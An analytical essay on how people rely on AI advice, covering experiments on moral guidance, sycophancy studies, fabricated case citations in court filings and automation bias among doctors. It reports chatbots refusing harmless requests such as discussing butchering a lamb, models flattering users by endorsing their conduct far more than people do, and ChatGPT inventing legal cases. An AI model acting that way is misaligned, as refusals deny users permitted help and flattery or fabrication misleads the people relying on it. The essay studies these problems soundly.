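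This can't be the whole explanation. Krügel and colleagues mention their own earlier experiments, in which people readily followed machines' recommendations despite warning signs and without being given any argument. Those experiments come closer to showing uncritical acceptance than the one with ChatGPT. This may happen partly because people who don't notice an influence see no need to correct for it. Someone can sincerely tell a researcher that she wouldn't trust a chatbot on a moral question while believing that a view she just picked up from one was hers all along.

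*A moral Turing test* complicates the question, because agreement itself seemed to depend on the supposed source. Its 230 participants judged justifications by humans and by the older GPT-3.5 models, and agreed more with those they believed to be human, whoever had actually written them. Yet in the hardest dilemmas, where saving several people means harming someone with one's own hands, they agreed more with the AI's text than with the human text, apparently while assuming that a person had written it. This preference was significant for only one of the two models.

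The researchers call this an anti-AI bias. But they didn't assign the labels, and participants were guessing the source. Someone who finds an answer cold or repellent may conclude that a machine wrote it, in which case the disagreement led to the belief. In the experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Wolff, where the researchers decided what to tell participants about the source, the label had little or no effect. This makes it more likely that the disagreement led to the belief, though bias could also play a part.

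For Aharoni's first route, this means concealing that advice comes from an AI probably isn't what makes it influential. The accountant would be about as open to a chatbot's argument if she knew a chatbot had written it.

### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025, rather than responses to questions chosen for an experiment. They used AI models to sort the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. Among other things, they looked for users leaving moral judgements to Claude. Asking "tell me if I'm a good person" would count as a moderate case if the user regularly sought such verdicts, and saying "I only trust your ethical guidance" would count as a severe one.

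Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would see between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases daily. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

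In the moderate and severe cases where users handed their moral judgement over to Claude, nearly all asked outright for a verdict, often on a partner or relative, and few pushed back. This resembles the uncritical acceptance Aharoni warned of, but the researchers selected these conversations because the users were treating Claude as a moral authority, so it's unsurprising that they seldom argued with it. These users are a small group, and their behaviour shows little about how most people treat moral advice.

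The researchers detected no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a value judgement at odds with their own values. They could only have detected one if the user had said so in the same conversation, which people rarely do. Actions are easier to detect, and in 0.018% of conversations there were signs that people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent partners or family members messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and later expressed regret with remarks like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

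Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind of reliance also got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who leave feedback may be unusual, and they might not still approve a month later. Still, the result suggests that people may not mark down an assistant that does too much of their thinking for them.

### Advice that agrees with the user

An adviser can also do harm by agreeing with whatever the person already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. To measure how common this is, Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. The models endorsed what the user had done or proposed 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

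The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a flattering or a non-flattering model over eight rounds of live chat. The table compares the flattering condition with the non-flattering one.

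| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, as one would expect when people have had time to form a view. The label again made no significant difference to either measure. No comparison included people who received no advice, so criticism may have caused some of the gap by making people more willing to apologise. The researchers measured what people intended to do and did not check whether anyone apologised.

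Participants rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the flattering model more. In an earlier version of the article with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a difference in rated quality of about 9%. They also found that the flattering model's replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why they made people less inclined to apologise.

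Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng wrote that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" and that a less agreeable chatbot might also seem less empathetic and less useful (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor and assistant. This weakens the 49% figure, since strangers on Reddit are probably blunter than friends, but it does not affect the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply.

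This could not have shown up in Aharoni's experiment, because everyone read the same passages, which GPT-4 had written in advance. A chatbot in conversation can fit its answer to the person asking. A sycophantic one will tell the accountant that loyalty matters and the sums are small if she lets slip that she would rather stay out of it, or praise her courage if she sounds indignant.

In both cases the chatbot is repeating her own opinion, so she isn't deferring to it in the usual sense. But she becomes more confident, because its answer looks like an independent second view. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Checking whether she agrees with the answer won't protect her, because she is bound to agree with it. She would do better to describe the situation as her colleague might and see whether the advice changes.

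## Legal and medical reliance, and the safeguards Aharoni wants

Aharoni's interest in chatbots began with law. In Georgia State University's press release, he said that some lawyers had begun consulting them, "for better or for worse". Aharoni and colleagues cite court briefs with invented cases as a sign that convincing bullshit had already reached morally relevant work. Court citations are easy to check, unlike moral verdicts, so law is a good place to see whether people check what AI tells them.

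### Invented cases in court

The best-known of these briefs came before P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, in 2023. He sanctioned the two lawyers who filed it because it was full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court cases involving such fabrications in April 2025. He had found 2,334 around the world by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

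Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. A few involve people who are supposed to catch such errors, such as judges and arbitrators. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI in *Payne v. State* (May 2026), in which Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that don't exist.

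Someone who files a brief citing an invented case has usually not tried to read it, which is a clear example of uncritical acceptance. But the database can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The number is probably large. Hicks mentions a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work. Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered".

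The numbers are also falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, so the decline doesn't show that lawyers have become more careful. But the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. In tests Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A free search tool will expose an invented case, but only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice a needless concession.

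### Would people act on a chatbot's legal advice?

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, compared people's willingness to act on legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. They prepared 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on a Reddit forum, and got an answer to each from ChatGPT and from a lawyer who specialised in the field. One hundred people living in the UK then read nine answers of each kind and rated how confident they would feel acting on each one, from 1 to 9. Half saw who had written each answer, while the others knew only that some came from lawyers and some from a language model.

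| Condition | ChatGPT | Lawyers | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | Yes |
| Source hidden, repeated with 78 new people | 7.08 | 6.82 | Yes |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | No |

Showing the source closed most of the gap, but only because the lawyers' ratings were higher. ChatGPT's were no lower, so people who knew a chatbot had written the advice seemed just as ready to act on it. This comparison is rough because each group had only 50 people, but it agrees with what Krügel and his colleagues found about labels on moral advice.

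The margins are small, and nobody had to act on the advice. The ratings also don't measure whether the advice was right, and in one case the two answers conflict. A homeowner wrote that the council had rejected his planned metal fence and told him to put up a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised complying and consulting a lawyer. The planning lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or lies in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT might give up a fence he was entitled to build.

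### The AI performance paradox

In his Munich talk of June 2025, Aharoni turned to medical triage, in which staff decide which patients need treatment first. He said that as AI gets better, "human performance will tend to decrease, because we rely on it". IEAI calls this the AI performance paradox. Even if the AI is better than professionals on average, he said, people will hand decisions over to it, "potentially beyond its scope of training".

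In an invented example of how this could happen, a doctor working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right. With an AI, she accepts its answer unless she spots a mistake. She catches four in five of its mistakes when she is alert, but only one in five once she has come to rely on it. For simplicity, she never overrules the AI when it is right.

| Cases the AI gets right alone | With an alert doctor | With a relying doctor |
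|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96 | 84 |
| 95 | 99 | 96 |
| 60 (unfamiliar patients) | 92 | 68 |

Suppose her hospital replaces an AI that gets 80 cases right with one that gets 95 right. If she was alert before and relaxes because the new system is so good, she goes from correcting 16 of the AI's mistakes to correcting one. The total stays at 96 correct cases, so her patients gain nothing from the better AI.

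They don't lose anything either, until the hospital starts seeing patients unlike those in the AI's training data. The AI's accuracy then drops to 60 percent. A doctor who relies on it gets 68 cases right, fewer than she would without it.

This can happen only if people become less watchful as an AI proves reliable and remain less watchful when it starts to fail. IEAI's account of Aharoni's triage research includes no sample size, task or results, so the evidence for both conditions has to come from other researchers.

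### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. The paradox predicts such a change, but the radiologists may simply have learned that the system was usually right. Patients' death rates did not change, although each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month.

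There is also some evidence that doctors fail to notice when an AI gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Afterwards, only six reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' trust in the AI fell slightly, so others may have sensed a problem without being able to identify it.

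*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the doctors could consult GPT-4o's unaltered suggestions. The other half could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the suggestions, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician.

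The doctors who received sound suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty suggestions, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The lower scores may reflect bad information rather than automation bias. Doctors would presumably also do worse after reading a textbook with errors. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers would have to show that doctors gave up a correct view because the machine disagreed, or that they would have resisted the same error from a colleague. The trial can't show either because it had no group without suggestions and no group with a human adviser. The remedy depends on the cause. Better models would reduce bad information, but if doctors favour machines over their own judgement,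 better models might make them even less watchful.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closer to showing automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists could see the images and knew how to read them, so many probably trusted the suggestion over what they saw. But the experiment was designed to win their trust and then mislead them, which is a harsher test than most doctors will face.

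Clinicians did much better in a study of skin disease that Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The researchers asked non-experts whether moles were cancerous and gave primary care providers the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. AI made the non-experts more accurate, but mainly because they deferred to a system that was usually right. They believed a language model's explanations, correct or not, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong suggestions did not mislead the clinicians.

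Orson Xu, the study's lead author, thinks this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. People with moral questions could be in either position. The accountant has probably been thinking about her colleague for weeks and can compare the chatbot's answer with her own thoughts, but someone who asks about a dilemma he has never considered has nothing to compare it with.

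### Doctors who ignore good advice

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser, which counts both the wrong advice that the person accepts and the right advice that the person rejects. The invented doctor gets 80 of 100 cases right alone, and the AI gets 95. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 76 cases, only the doctor in four, only the AI in 19, and neither in one. She would therefore miss the four cases if she always followed the AI, and the 19 if she always ignored it.

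Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found this second kind of mistake in an experiment with professional radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who saw accurate predictions made the right treatment decision 81% of the time, compared with 76% without AI. The AI alone would have been right 91% of the time.

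Doctors in ordinary practice also don't always adopt what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which the researchers looked for traces of a chatbot's assessments in doctors' notes. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but we can infer little from it about what the doctors would have done with a bad assessment.

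An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues, according to Medical Economics, that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also beats doctors working with AI, so human oversight might make care worse. Aharoni would probably resist this conclusion, which implies removing a doctor who adds nothing. That would be reasonable for the 95-case AI if the doctor really added nothing, but it would leave nobody to catch the AI's errors when unfamiliar patients arrive. The skin study suggests that this matters, because the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when the symptoms were atypical.

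### What Aharoni proposes

In the 2024 article, Aharoni and colleagues called for more research and for policies on "technical, legal, and business strategies" to keep conversations with chatbots safe. They didn't say what those strategies should be.

In his interview with Dolan that May, Aharoni said that private companies have "a huge amount of leeway to self-regulate" and that, until governments catch up, workers and parents must educate themselves and their children. He cited the chatbot that refused to discuss butchering a lamb as an example of overly strict guardrails, but he also thought that chatbots with more "wiggle room" become dangerous. He said developers had not yet found the line between safety and irrelevance.

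These guardrails stop a chatbot from answering, so they do little about the danger Aharoni is best known for warning of, which is that people uncritically accept answers that look acceptable. Education addresses that danger more directly. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, far more than most parents will ever get, and the faulty suggestions still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so there is no way to tell how much the course helped.

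By June 2025, according to IEAI's account, Aharoni was urging a move "from regulation to a human-centered design approach". That sounds like giving up on rules, but his quoted words are milder. He saw an opportunity for scientists to go "beyond a list of rules" and draw up "a list of design features that actually help people". IEAI's *Speaker Series on “Pandora’s Bots?* (2025), the announcement of the talk, promised "a novel method" for improving how people and AI work together on medical decisions. Neither the announcement nor the account names any features or specifies who would have to adopt them. It is also unclear whether a feature meant for triage would suit moral advice.

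The skin study makes a more definite suggestion, that users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, because people who saw the AI's explanation first deferred to it more. This may not help users notice a failing system, though. In the experiment with 48 participants, the half who judged the cases before seeing the AI's recommendation were no better than the others at noticing that the AI was getting worse.

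A developer could also have the AI withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* found that this limited the damage from automation bias but led to more false negatives, in which clinicians missed something that was there.

*Beyond AI advice* examines a design in which the AI judges each case separately from a doctor instead of giving advice. A second doctor decides when they disagree. With the invented numbers, and assuming that everyone's mistakes are unrelated, this design gets about 94 cases right with the good AI and 83 with the one facing unfamiliar patients, compared with 96 and 68 for the doctor who relies on the AI. The hospital would lose a little accuracy in normal times but be much better protected when the AI fails, and it would have to pay for the second doctor.

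Committing first is the easiest of these designs to apply to moral advice. A chatbot could ask the accountant what she thinks she should do, and why, before giving its own view. But a sycophantic chatbot could then simply agree with her answer.

### Which rules reach a moral question

Participants in the 2024 experiment mildly favoured regulation. The researchers asked how strongly they would regulate the moral information that chatbots share, and the average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. Support for holding AI systems responsible for what they share was similar, at 3.52. The researchers didn't mention a particular rule or its possible drawbacks in either question, so the answers don't show whether people would accept more refusals like the one that annoyed Aharoni.

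The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. The high-risk uses include emergency triage and legal research for judges, but not a lawyer's research for a client. EU lawmakers have postponed the start of these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. The requirements won't cover someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to report a colleague.

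Disclosure laws do apply to that conversation. The AI Act requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. California has a similar rule for companion chatbots that a user might mistake for a person. These laws address the first of Aharoni's two routes to harm, in which people unknowingly take moral guidance from a computer. They do little for the accountant, who already knows the advice comes from a machine. A label also seems unlikely to make people much more careful, judging by the experiments of Krügel, Wolff, and Schneiders and colleagues.

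Developers' own rules come closest to addressing the problem. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave, models should not flatter users or encourage emotional dependence, and should present the main views fairly on contested questions. These rules cover the accountant's question, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them, which is the leeway Aharoni complained about. Written rules also don't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the models that Cheng and her colleagues found to be sycophantic.
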